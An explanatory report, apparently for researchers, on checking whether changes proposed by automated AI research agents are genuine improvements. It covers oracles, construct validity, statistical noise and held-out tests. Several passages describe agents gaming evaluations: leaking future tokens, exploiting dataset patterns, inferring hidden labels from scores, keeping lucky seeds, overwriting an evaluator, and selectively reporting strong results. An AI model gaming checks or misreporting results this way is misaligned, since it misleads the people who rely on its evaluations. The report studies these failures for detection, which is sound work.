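# Judging whether AI-proposed changes to AI systems are real improvements without human oracles

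## Automated AI research and the missing correct answer

Automated AI research is AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. An AI agent, which is a language model that can run programs and act on their output, suggests a change to a model or tool, writes the code, runs an experiment and gets a score. If the score beats the current version's, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it drops the change and tries another. Human researchers have long worked in roughly this way, but they looked at the results as they went. An automated loop can repeat hundreds of times before anyone looks, so a great deal depends on whether a higher score means a better system.

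In this report, the proposer is the agent that suggests and implements a change. The evaluator is whatever scores the change, whether that is a set of tests, a program, another model or a person.

A proposer might change a model's training data, for example by deleting duplicate web pages. It might change the training code, such as the rule that sets how far the model's parameters move after each batch of text. It can also change the program that the agent runs on, such as by adding a step that reruns a project's tests after every edit.

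### A loop in practice

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a loop of this kind in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. They ran the experiments rather than just reading the proposals because they had found in earlier work that research ideas from language models often look convincing to experts but fail when human researchers try them out.

The proposer writes a batch of ideas in ordinary language. For each idea, a model drafts ten versions of the code change in parallel and gets up to two chances to repair a draft that does not fit the existing code. The system takes the first version that fits, finds free processors, runs the experiment and records the result. In the next round, the proposer sees earlier ideas and their scores. At first it spends half its effort on combining ideas that beat the starting point and half on ideas unlike any tried before. The share for combining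 grows as the search goes on. Over ten rounds, each model produced 500 ideas for one task and 800 for the other.

One task was to train a small language model quickly. The starting code took 35.9 minutes to bring the model's error in predicting unseen text down to a set level. The best recipe from the search took 19.7 minutes, while the best human entry took 2.1. The other task was to improve a somewhat larger model's accuracy in mathematics within a fixed training time. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% reached by the best student in a Stanford graduate course that set the task as an assignment.

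In the search on the speed task, Si and colleagues gave every run 25 minutes and scored it by the reciprocal of the final prediction error. They did not use training time as the score because runs of very different lengths are awkward to manage. Their score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the property of interest. Training time is arguably a proxy too, since the larger hope is to find recipes that also help much bigger models.

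A proxy can improve without any improvement in what it is meant to measure. Several times during early development, the models altered the attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates words to one another, in a way that let information about later words leak into the prediction. A network with access to the next word can predict it easily, so its error falls and its score rises even though it is no better at language. This is called reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting how it is computed instead of doing the intended task. The term need not imply intent, since a proposer receives the same reward whether it finds a leak by accident or by searching for one.

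Si and colleagues closed the leak by making the evaluation predict one word-piece at a time, and they froze the evaluation settings. For the mathematics task, they put the validation code in a separate file that the automated system could neither read nor change. This protects the test from tampering, but a held-out test must be kept from the proposer and not used to choose among its proposals. The 69.4% accuracy is not a held-out result, because the search picked its winners by their accuracy on the same validation questions. Accuracy on a fresh set of questions, used once at the end, would be stronger evidence that the method is better at mathematics and not just at that validation set.

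### How much research works this way

Companies now use AI agents for a good part of their own research. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. Reuters (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that the share was 1% in March, and that Claude worked with people on more than 90% of the research and ran no part of it fully autonomously. The estimate appears in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and relies on ratings by the company's own models, so it is itself an automated evaluation. It also covers all the work Claude led, not only the work that runs as a closed loop with a score at the end.

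There are too many results to check each one by hand. According to Reuters, about 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic screen checked more than a billion actions before they ran and blocked about one in 47,000. Such a screen can stop a harmful action, but it cannot establish that an experiment's result means what it appears to.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar stage. The company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

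It is harder to say whether all this makes models improve faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying the question at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. But the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The speed-up may well be real, but Lorica points out that much of the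 evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where results are easiest to check.

### Oracles and the oracle problem

Software engineers met this difficulty long before anyone automated AI research. The usual way to test a program is to run it on an input and compare the output with the correct one. This requires an oracle, which is anything that decides whether a result is correct, such as a specification, a known answer, another program or a person. The oracle problem is the difficulty of testing a system when no oracle is both reliable and practical to use.

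In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable" programs, for which it is not feasible to compare the output with a known correct answer. The name is a little misleading, because people can still test these programs in other ways. Patel and Hierons (2018), in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems*, take from her work the case of a program written to discover new knowledge, and give machine learning as an example. There would be little reason to write such a program if somebody already had the answers. Automated AI research has this problem at two levels. The model in training may give answers that nobody can mark. The research loop then produces a claim that some change improved the model, and nobody can look up whether that claim is correct.

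Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, make the idea precise. Write *a* for a record of what a tester did to a system and how the system responded. An oracle *D* takes such a record and returns true or false, though it may have no verdict on some records. The ground truth *G* is an imaginary oracle that covers every case and is always right. Then:

- *D* is sound if *D(a)* implies *G(a)*, so that whatever it accepts is correct.
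- *D* is complete if *G(a)* implies *D(a)*, so that it accepts whatever is correct.

Oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete. The leak in the speed task was a failure of soundness, since the score favoured a change that did not improve the model. An example of a failure of completeness would be a training method that helps only after an hour. It would lose every 25-minute contest, and the loop would discard it without anyone noticing. Nobody has access to *G* except in trivial cases, so it is hard even to find out how often an evaluator errs.

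Many evaluators in AI research are also noisy, and Barr and colleagues allow for this with an oracle that returns a probability. If the oracle does meaningfully better than a coin toss on a given case, repeating it enough times gives any desired level of confidence. Repetition doesn't help on cases where the oracle lacks that advantage, such as when an exploit fools the evaluator every time.

Their survey sorts oracles by where the verdict comes from. A *specified* oracle is a formal statement of what the system should do, such as the rule that a squaring program must return *i²* when given *i*. AI research has some specified oracles for side conditions, such as a limit on training time, but very few for the property that matters. A *derived* oracle is based on other material, such as the system's documentation or its previous version. An *implicit* oracle checks for behavior that is wrong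 in almost any program, typically a crash. A training run whose error turns into a meaningless value is a similar failure. When none of these oracles can decide, a *human* oracle has to judge, using informal expectations and unwritten knowledge of the field.

Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 on test oracles. Of these, 317 dealt with specified oracles, 245 with derived oracles, and only 56 with what to do when no automatic oracle is available. Derived oracles have the most to offer AI research. Metamorphic testing checks whether outputs change together as they should when inputs change, and differential testing compares several systems on the same input. Mutation testing evaluates the checks themselves by planting known faults and counting how many they catch.

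### Why the answer is missing

"No ground truth" can describe several quite different situations, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Often the correct answer can be found but costs too much to get, so a bigger budget helps. To learn whether a change to the training data improves a large model, a company could train the model twice, with and without the change. Doing that for 800 ideas would be too expensive, so the company tests them on a small model and hopes that the ranking carries over to the large one. Having people check outputs by hand also costs money, and Barr and colleagues treat that cost as a problem in its own right.

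In other cases there is a definite answer, but it arrives too late. Developers may have to decide this week whether to keep a change to a coding agent, but it takes two years to find out whether people can still maintain the software the agent writes. Spending more money does not shorten the wait much. The best one can do is rely on an early sign and check later whether it predicted the outcome.

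Some answers are contested. People disagree about what makes an essay good or how far a model should go along with a risky request, and they may still disagree when they have all the facts. An evaluator can judge these questions consistently only by applying one side's standard, and somebody has to choose that standard.

Finally, a change may be beyond what human judges can assess. An agent might submit thousands of lines of code, or an argument in a branch of mathematics that its reviewers do not know. People can still give a verdict, but it is no longer good evidence, and paying more reviewers of the same kind or waiting longer does not improve it much. People worry most about this situation with very capable systems, though cost is probably the more common obstacle in day-to-day research.

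Here, "without human oracles" means that no person judges whether each proposed change really worked, though people still take part in the research. Si and colleagues chose the two tasks, wrote the scoring rules and repaired them after the leaks. At OpenAI, people still decide what to work on, which findings deserve a follow-up, and whether to release a system or halt work on it.

### What proof offers and testing does not

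Mathematics has an automatic oracle of very high quality. If a mathematician or an AI writes a proof in the formal language of Lean, a proof-checking program, Lean can verify that every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. The check is the same no matter who wrote the proof or how many attempts failed before it. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim, but this is usually far less work than checking the proof.

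Whether a training change makes a model better depends on the data, the size of the model, what users will ask next month and what "better" means. No agreed set of axioms covers all of that. A researcher has only a finite number of measurements, and the improvement they show may not generalise. The number of failed attempts also matters, because someone who tries enough useless changes will eventually see one score well by luck.

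In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described what self-improvement would look like if it met the mathematical standard. His Gödel machine is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself. It starts with axioms describing its code, its hardware, what it knows of its environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for how well things are going. While the program does its ordinary work, part of it searches for proofs. It makes a rewrite only after proving that switching now gives higher expected utility than keeping its current code and continuing to search. The comparison therefore includes later opportunities, such as better rewrites the machine might find if it waited.

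A loop that relies on testing gives up most of this, because a test covers only the inputs somebody thought to include. The proof covers every consequence that affects utility, including how today's change affects the machine's ability to make good changes later. But testing is feasible in practice. Nobody knows how to write axioms that capture how a large neural network will behave among its users, and even in principle, some beneficial rewrites can't be proved from a given set of axioms. For this reason, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system that borrows the name, replaces the proof with benchmark tests.

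Even with a proof, the Gödel machine's guarantee covers only the utility function its designers wrote down. If that function is a poor proxy for what they wanted, the machine will make changes that provably raise the proxy.

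## What it means for an improvement to be real

A change to an AI system is a real improvement if the system does its intended job better with the change than without it. This has to hold in the conditions where people will use the system and at equal cost, and the change must not do unacceptable damage elsewhere. Write *S* for the system without the change and *S′* for the same system with it. The change is a real improvement if

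*Q(S′ | U, c) − Q(S | U, c) ≥ d*

and, for every *j*,

*Hⱼ(S′ | U, c) − Hⱼ(S | U, c) ≤ tⱼ*.

Here *Q* is the average level of the intended property, *U* stands for the conditions of use, and *c* is the cost, which is the same on both sides. The smallest gain worth having, *d*, is greater than zero. Each *Hⱼ* measures a harm or loss, such as the share of wrong answers in one language, and *tⱼ* is the largest increase in it that people will accept.

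Evaluators can't observe these averages directly, so they have to estimate them. In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) turn the first inequality into a test. They fix the baseline, the scoring rule and the smallest useful gain before the agent starts work, and they keep the final test data sealed. The change passes if a lower confidence bound on its gain is at least the smallest useful gain. Suppose the smallest useful gain is 2 points, and the measured gain is 3 points with a lower bound of 1. The gain is very probably above zero, but the change fails because the true gain might be less than 2 points.

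This covers only the first inequality. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that can revise the program directing its own work, and its acceptance rule comes closer to the whole definition. A fixed component accepts a revision only if the revision passes checks on policy, cost, the tasks used in the search, and held-out tasks.

### What each part of the definition rules out

A new method can easily beat a poorly tuned baseline. For years, most developers of language models used AdamW, an optimizer, which is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Many papers claimed that a new optimizer was 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten rivals, tuning each one separately. It found that changing only the step size in a widely copied training recipe made AdamW up to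 twice as fast on a small model. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, so much of the claimed gain came from AdamW's poor settings in the earlier comparisons.

The same experiments show why the definition has to mention conditions of use. The best new optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The ranking also depended on how much data the model trained on, and two optimizers could swap places late in a run. Switching is a real and fairly large improvement for someone who trains small models, but it might help someone who trains large ones very little, which the small-model result alone would not reveal.

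Costs are easy to leave out of a comparison. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven AI models as research agents on 36 long tasks, three times each. Taking the best of the three runs, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 on a scale from 0 to 1 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.772, but Opus cost an average of $89.90 per task and GPT-5.5 cost $16.50. A team that switched from GPT-5.5 to Opus would gain 0.018 at more than five times the price, and might have gained more by spending the difference on extra attempts with GPT-5.5. A comparison should also separate the cost of running a changed system from the cost of finding the change, which a team pays only once.

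The limits on losses matter because an average can rise while something important gets worse. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) describes an agent working to improve a model that predicts how much land burns in wildfires. The model predicted too much fire in places that rarely burn. Lowering its predictions was an obvious remedy, but this can ruin them for places that do burn, such as boreal forests. In one run, the agent produced two versions with almost the same worldwide score, 0.6774 and 0.6767. The first lowered the score for boreal regions by 0.086 and the second by only 0.004. An agent that went by the worldwide score would have kept the first. A separate language model, which looked at the regional results, rejected it. This one clear case doesn't show how often such losses happen, but nothing about it is specific to wildfires.

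Somebody also has to decide which losses to look for. In an August 2026 study of automated work on alignment failures, Anthropic rejected methods only if they harmed a limited set of capabilities chosen beforehand, and it warned that the accepted methods might have harmed other capabilities.

### Construct validity

The hardest term in the formula is usually *Q*. Psychologists have the same trouble with personality, which they cannot observe directly and have to infer from tests. They call the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure "construct validity". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models and defines it as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the ability or trait of interest.

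A benchmark consists of a phenomenon to be measured, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is to solve school word problems, and the metric is the share of final answers that match the key exactly. A change can raise the metric without improving the phenomenon if the task is a poor test of the phenomenon or the metric is a poor measure of performance on the task.

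The task may cover too little of the phenomenon. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that does not allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's results don't predict how well it handles larger numbers. A task can also demand skills unrelated to the phenomenon. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed require answers in a particular format, and a model that only learns the format will score higher.

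One can look for evidence of construct validity by checking whether the score predicts performance in real use, whether it agrees with other tests of the same ability, or whether it stays the same when only an unrelated ability changes. This takes work, and many benchmark designers skip it. Of the 445 benchmarks in the review, 53% came with some evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most (78%) defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested. A research loop that takes its score from a published benchmark inherits these weaknesses.

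### Gains that fall short

People use four weaker standards in place of the full definition. A *measured* gain is just a higher score. A *statistically significant* gain is larger than chance would plausibly produce if the change did nothing, though the usual calculation is invalid when someone picks the highest of many noisy scores. A *reproducible* gain appears again when someone repeats the experiment. A gain *transfers* if it also appears on data not used to find the change. Each is worth having, but a change can meet all four and still not be a real improvement.

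Measured gains often fail to transfer to new data. In *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents improve programs that predict the properties of molecules, such as how quickly the liver breaks down a drug. The agents could see scores on validation data. After the search, the researchers scored each chosen program once on test data whose answers the agents had never been able to access. In one group of tasks, changes to the prediction model raised the validation score by 4.1% over the baseline but the test score by only 0.3%. In another, extra training data raised the validation score by 2.2% but lowered the test score by 1.9%.

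But many gains hold up. Changes to the prediction model in that second group of tasks raised the test score by 4.2%, while a standard automated tuning program with the same number of trials raised it by 0.6%. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that in each of 20 scientific prediction tasks, at least one AI agent improved on the published method, by between 1.1% and 64.4%. Held-out scores were consistent with these gains, and AI auditors found no misconduct in any run.

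A gain can be significant and reproducible and still mislead. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the answers that earned a reward more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review a strange result in which researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B rewards at random and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. With correct rewards it rose by 29.1. Luck in the choice of problems would rarely produce a difference of more than about six points, so the gain from random rewards was far too large to be explained that way. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the experiment and also saw a clear gain.

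Yet random rewards carry no information about mathematics. Wu and colleagues suspected that the problems were already in Qwen's original training data. They gave Qwen the first 60% of each problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Llama 3.1, another company's model, did so in 3.8% of cases. On a benchmark published after Qwen's release, its rate was zero. They then generated new arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have memorised. Correct rewards still gave steady gains on these, but random rewards did not.

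The explanation is not settled. Gupta and Joshi list two other possibilities. The training procedure may strengthen Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in code, or strong models may benefit from almost any training of this sort. But the gain mostly vanished on the 2025 AIME problems, and other model families gained little or got worse. The result is worthless as evidence that random rewards teach mathematics, whichever of the three explanations is right.

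A gain can also transfer to new problems without being a real improvement. Suppose a developer wants a model that can judge whether a program is correct. The developer collects programs written by five language models, one of which is much better at coding than the rest. An agent finds a change that raises the judge's accuracy on 2,000 test programs from 70% to 80%, a clearly significant gain. Ten more training runs give the same result, and accuracy also rises on a new set of harder problems. But the judge has only learned to recognise each model's style and favour programs by the best one. This still works on the harder problems because the same five models wrote the solutions. The judge is no better than before at assessing a program that a user wrote.

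### The automated weak-to-strong researchers

Something very similar happened in an April 2026 experiment. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the research problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model has to learn a task from a weaker teacher model whose labels are often wrong. The researchers care about this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the experiment, a model with 0.5 billion parameters taught one with 4 billion.

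Their score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

*PGR = (method − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)*

"Method" is the strong model's performance after it learns from the weak teacher, "teacher" is the teacher's own performance, and "ceiling" is the strong model's performance when trained on the true labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% has a PGR of 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the strong model only matches its teacher, and negative if it does worse.

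The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Then nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, worked in parallel for five days, a combined 800 hours. Each started from a different vague suggestion, and they shared results and code through a forum. They had no access to the true labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked and get back a PGR. Their best method reached 0.97. The whole search cost about $18,000.

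This result is impressive, but it establishes less than the gap between 0.23 and 0.97 suggests. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, the 0.97 is not a held-out result, because the agents chose their methods by that same score. The same is true of the 69.4% in Si and colleagues' mathematics task. The agents also had much more time than the two people, so the comparison doesn't show whether they had better ideas or made more attempts.

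The researchers therefore tried two of the agents' methods on two other tasks, judging answers to mathematics problems and judging computer programs. They allowed new numerical settings but no changes to the methods themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was still twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's own guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

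Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary says this was the agents' most effective method, but the technical report says it was a different one, with a PGR of 0.78. That method estimates how likely the weak teacher is to be wrong on each example, combines this with the strong model's own preferences, and trains on the corrected labels. On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues think a better way of eliciting them might have helped. Nobody has shown that the method with a PGR of 0.97 would work in production, though one trial of a different method can't show that it would fail.

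The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had foreseen:

- On mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so an agent could ignore the teacher and pick that.
- On coding, agents worked out which programs came from the same language model, and which of those models tended to be right.
- Some agents ran the programs and read off whether they worked.
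- Some trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and built the next one from it.
- Some inferred hidden labels from the way their score moved when they altered a prediction.

The researchers had tried hard to prevent this, for instance by balancing correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty so that difficulty alone would not reveal which programs were correct. When they patched the setup, the agents found new tricks. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours. According to Anthropic, the team detected and disqualified these entries, so the reported scores do not depend on the tricks the team knew about.

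Such shortcuts are uncommon but not extremely rare. Li and colleagues used a language model to classify 252 solutions, the best from each model on each of their tasks. It classified 16 as exploiting some feature of the evaluation. Only three were novel approaches, a label the researchers checked by hand.

### "It scores higher on unseen data, so it is real"

The usual defence against shortcuts is to test on data that the system has never encountered. Set out in full, the argument goes like this:

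1. The system with the change scores higher than the system without it on some set of data.
2. Nobody used those data to train the system or to choose the change.
3. If the gain came from a quirk of the original data, it would not appear on these.
4. So the gain comes from the intended property.
5. The property will show up in the same way in use, at equal cost and without unacceptable losses.
6. So the improvement is real.

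The second premise was false for the 0.97, but that is a fault in one experiment, which a single test at the end would fix. The fifth premise needs separate evidence, because a higher score on new data does not show costs or harms that the score leaves out.

The third premise is the weak point. Wen and colleagues had built a harder test into each task, using out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from the training data. The mathematics test used competition problems from another source, and the coding test used more difficult problems. On both tasks, some high-scoring methods that exploited patterns in the dataset also did well on these tests, although a system that had only learned quirks of the training data should have done badly.

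The likely reason is that the new data differed in the wrong respect. An agent can still recognise which model wrote a solution to a harder coding problem if the same models wrote the solutions to both sets. In mathematics, the most common answer may well be right on competition problems too. An out-of-distribution test changes only some features of the data, so it doesn't rule out shortcuts that depend on features that stayed the same.

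Entirely new datasets can expose some of what these tests miss. The agents' second method did well on the chat task, whose score already included out-of-distribution data, and its narrowness became clear only when it was applied to coding. Wen and colleagues recommend that agents use several datasets during the search and that researchers then test the results on entirely new ones.

I would not want to lean on the reply too heavily, a cautious reader might say, and the evidence supports that caution.

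The second method's failure on coding shows that a new dataset can reveal a method's limits, but not that new datasets catch shortcuts, because Wen and colleagues do not report trying the shortcuts on one. A new dataset will expose a shortcut only if the dataset lacks the pattern the shortcut uses. Picking the most common answer, for example, could work on almost any set of mathematics problems that the models usually get right.

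Before choosing test data, it helps to decide which rival explanation the test should rule out. Wu and colleagues suspected that memorisation explained the gain from random rewards, so they generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. The gain disappeared on these problems. The test was persuasive because memorisation and real learning would produce different results. It could not have ruled out a shortcut that also works on new arithmetic problems.

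A new dataset also stops being new once people use it to choose between methods. A poor result on a new dataset does not always mean that the original gain was false. The second method may be a real improvement for chat and mathematics, as long as nobody claims that it works for code.

### Kinds of artifact

An artifact is a measured gain without a real improvement behind it. The main kinds differ in where the higher score comes from.

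| Artifact | Source of the higher score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Luck in the test items or random seeds, or in picking the best of many attempts | Training with many seeds and keeping the luckiest model |
| Leakage | The answers, or information that gives them away, reach the system | Qwen's apparent memory of MATH-500 problems, found by Wu and colleagues |
| Shortcut | A pattern that goes with the right answer in the test data but not reliably in use | Judging a program by which model wrote it |
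| Wrong construct | The score measures something other than the intended property | Learning the answer format of a benchmark |
| Hidden cost | The changed system gets more computing, time or tuning than the baseline | New optimizers against a badly tuned AdamW |
| Displaced harm | The change does damage that the score omits or averages away | Worse fire predictions for boreal forests, in the work of Srinivasan and Paragiri |
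| Tampering | The system alters the evaluator, its files or its records | A model that learned to overwrite its evaluator, described by Gupta and Joshi |

The tampering case was extreme. By the end, the model was cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the coding problems.

A change with a hidden cost or a displaced harm may really improve the intended property, but it still fails the definition because the comparison was unfair or the losses were too great. In the other five cases, the property itself improved less than it appeared to, or not at all.

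The boundaries are not always sharp. The agents that inferred hidden labels from their scores did so deliberately, but they did not change the evaluator, so this fits better under leakage than under tampering. The agents that ran the programs got correct labels by a sensible method. Their gain is an artifact only because the experiment was about learning from a weak teacher. For a developer who wanted to know which programs work, running them would be a real improvement.

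Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, use a shorter list for AI systems that carry out whole research projects: poor choice of benchmarks, data leakage, misuse of metrics, and selection of results after the fact. Poor benchmarks and misused metrics mostly lead to measuring the wrong construct, while selecting results after the fact can make chance look like improvement. They tested two systems and found that neither peeked at test data during training. But when deciding what to report, both favoured experiments with strong test results, even if the training or validation results were weak.

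Luo and colleagues also had a language model look for these faults. It classified 51% of cases correctly, about the same as chance, when it was given only the finished paper, and 74% when it was also given the logs and code.

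## Gains that come from chance and from repeated testing

Chance alone can produce a large measured gain if an agent makes enough attempts. Suppose an agent tries 150 changes to a model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time, and none of the changes has any effect. The evaluator scores each version on 200 questions. Each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so about two thirds of the versions will score between 46.5% and 53.5%. But the agent keeps only the best one. The highest of 150 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean. That is about 9 percentage points here, so the agent will report that it raised accuracy from 50% to 59%.

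The number of attempts is realistic, since Anthropic chose its best method from about 150 in its August 2026 study of alignment failures. The inflation in the best score grows slowly with more attempts, from about 5 points with ten worthless changes to about 11 with a thousand. It shrinks faster with more questions, and with 3,200 per change, the best of the 150 would look only about 2 points better than it is.

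An ordinary significance test at the 5% level does not solve the problem, because seven or eight of the 150 worthless changes would pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so here a change would need to gain about 12 points to pass. This keeps out the false gains, but about seven times in eight it would also reject a change that really adds 8 points.

Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in loops where small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model writes four new versions, and the loop keeps the best if it beats the current one. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 hidden items that the loop never used. When the loop chose its winners on 16 items, its final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on the hidden items. With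 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. On one task, sorting bank customers' queries, the score in the 16-item loops rose by 12.5 points, but accuracy on the hidden items did not rise.

An inflated gain can still be partly real. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a published tool that improves a model's instructions. With 16 validation items, the reported gain at classifying questions was 38.8 points, but the gain on hidden items was 19.2.

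### Correcting a score for luck

If one knows roughly how much luck a score contains, one can estimate how much of a gain to believe. Let *x* be the measured gain from a change, *v* its true value and *e* the error, so that *x = v + e*. Suppose that true values vary from one change to the next with mean *μ* and variance *s²*, and that the errors have mean zero and variance *σ²* and are independent of the true values. Then *x* has variance *s² + σ²*. Its covariance with *v* is just *s²*, since the error has nothing to do with *v*. If both are normally distributed, the expected value of *v* for a given *x* lies on a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance of *x*:

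*E[v | x] = μ + (s² / (s² + σ²)) (x − μ)*

The correction moves each score towards the average, and moves it further when there is more noise. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and the average change has no effect. The corrected gain is then about a quarter of the measured gain, so a measured gain of 10 points suggests a real gain of about 2.5. If the average change instead lowers the score by 3 points, the same measured gain suggests a real gain of only about 0.2.

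The formula does not include the number of attempts. If the true values and errors are independent across changes, then once we know a change's own score, the other 149 scores give us no more information about it. Trying more changes produces a more extreme winning score, and the formula subtracts more points from extreme scores.

*μ* and *s²* are usually unknown, so Hu and Tang estimated them by scoring every proposal on the hidden items. The first rewrite of a crude instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version. So the average proposal did harm, as in the second case above. They also adjusted the formula to shrink each rewrite's score towards the average of its round, because all four rewrites in a round are compared with the same current version, and any chance error in that version's score affects all four comparisons equally. With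 16 items, the best rewrite's true lead over that average was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead.

A loop can estimate the ratio from its own records, but with 16 items, a single run gives only a rough estimate. The normal-distribution formula also gives scores too much weight when a few disastrous rewrites widen the spread of true effects, and it doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors or deliberate exploits.

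### Pairing, repeated runs and fresh tests

Scoring both versions of a model on the same questions reduces noise without adding questions. The two versions usually agree on most questions, and only the ones where they differ affect the comparison. If they differ on a share *q* of the questions and the true gain is *Δ*, the variance of the measured gain is *(q − Δ²)/n* for *n* questions. Suppose they differ on 10% of 200 questions and the true gain is close to zero. The standard error is then about 2.2 points, compared with 5 points if each version had its own 200 questions. With separate questions, each version would need 1,000 to match the smaller error.

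Repeated training runs reduce a different kind of noise. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training data, and some seeds give better results by chance. If chance in training has a standard deviation of 3 points and chance in the choice of questions has one of 2, a single run has a total error of about 3.6 points. Averaging nine runs reduces this to 2.2, but more runs can't reduce it below 2 because they all use the same questions. Keeping the best run instead of averaging, as some of the agents in the weak-to-strong experiment did, adds another round of selection.

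A fresh test removes the winner's curse, which pairing and repetition only reduce. After the search, the evaluator scores the winner once on questions that played no part in choosing it. In the example with 150 worthless changes, the winner's expected score on 200 new questions is 50%. The test adds 200 answers to the 30,000 already used in the search. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions of their 16-item loops on 64 fresh items, at a tenth of the cost of the search. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many of the gains, and Hu and Tang estimate that confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

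Many fresh tests are much too small. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent whose held-out sets mostly had four to eight cases, so one case was worth 12 to 25 points. In its largest test, the score rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used in the search and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The held-out rise is a net gain of two cases, which is weak evidence of generalisation, though the paper presents this result as its only defensible evidence.

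A fresh score also measures only the winner of one search. A company that plans to run the same search on many products may care more about how good its winners are on average. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. Its method, SIREN, freezes a shortlist of candidates after the search and repeatedly splits a separate pool of questions in two. One part sets how much weight each candidate gets, and the other scores the weighted result. The average over many splits reflects both the uncertainty about which candidate is best and the noise in its score. It does not cover the luck of the original search, because the shortlist stays fixed.

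### Why a held-out test wears out

A loop rarely stops after one test. If the winner fails on the fresh questions, the agent makes another change and tests it on the same questions. By then the questions are no longer fresh, because the earlier results have influenced what the agent proposes.

Letting a proposer see its scores between attempts is worse than just making many attempts, because the proposer can learn about the particular items in the test. If a researcher instead fixes *m* candidates before anyone sees the test, the number of items needed to score them all accurately grows only with the logarithm of *m*.

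*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple way to raise a test score without knowing anything about the task. An attacker submits random answers to a yes-or-no test many times, keeps the submissions that score slightly above 50% by luck, and takes their majority answer on each item. The majority vote adds together the small advantages of the kept submissions. After *k* submissions on *n* items, the combined answers score above 50% by an amount that grows with √(k/n), but their expected score on new items is still 50%.

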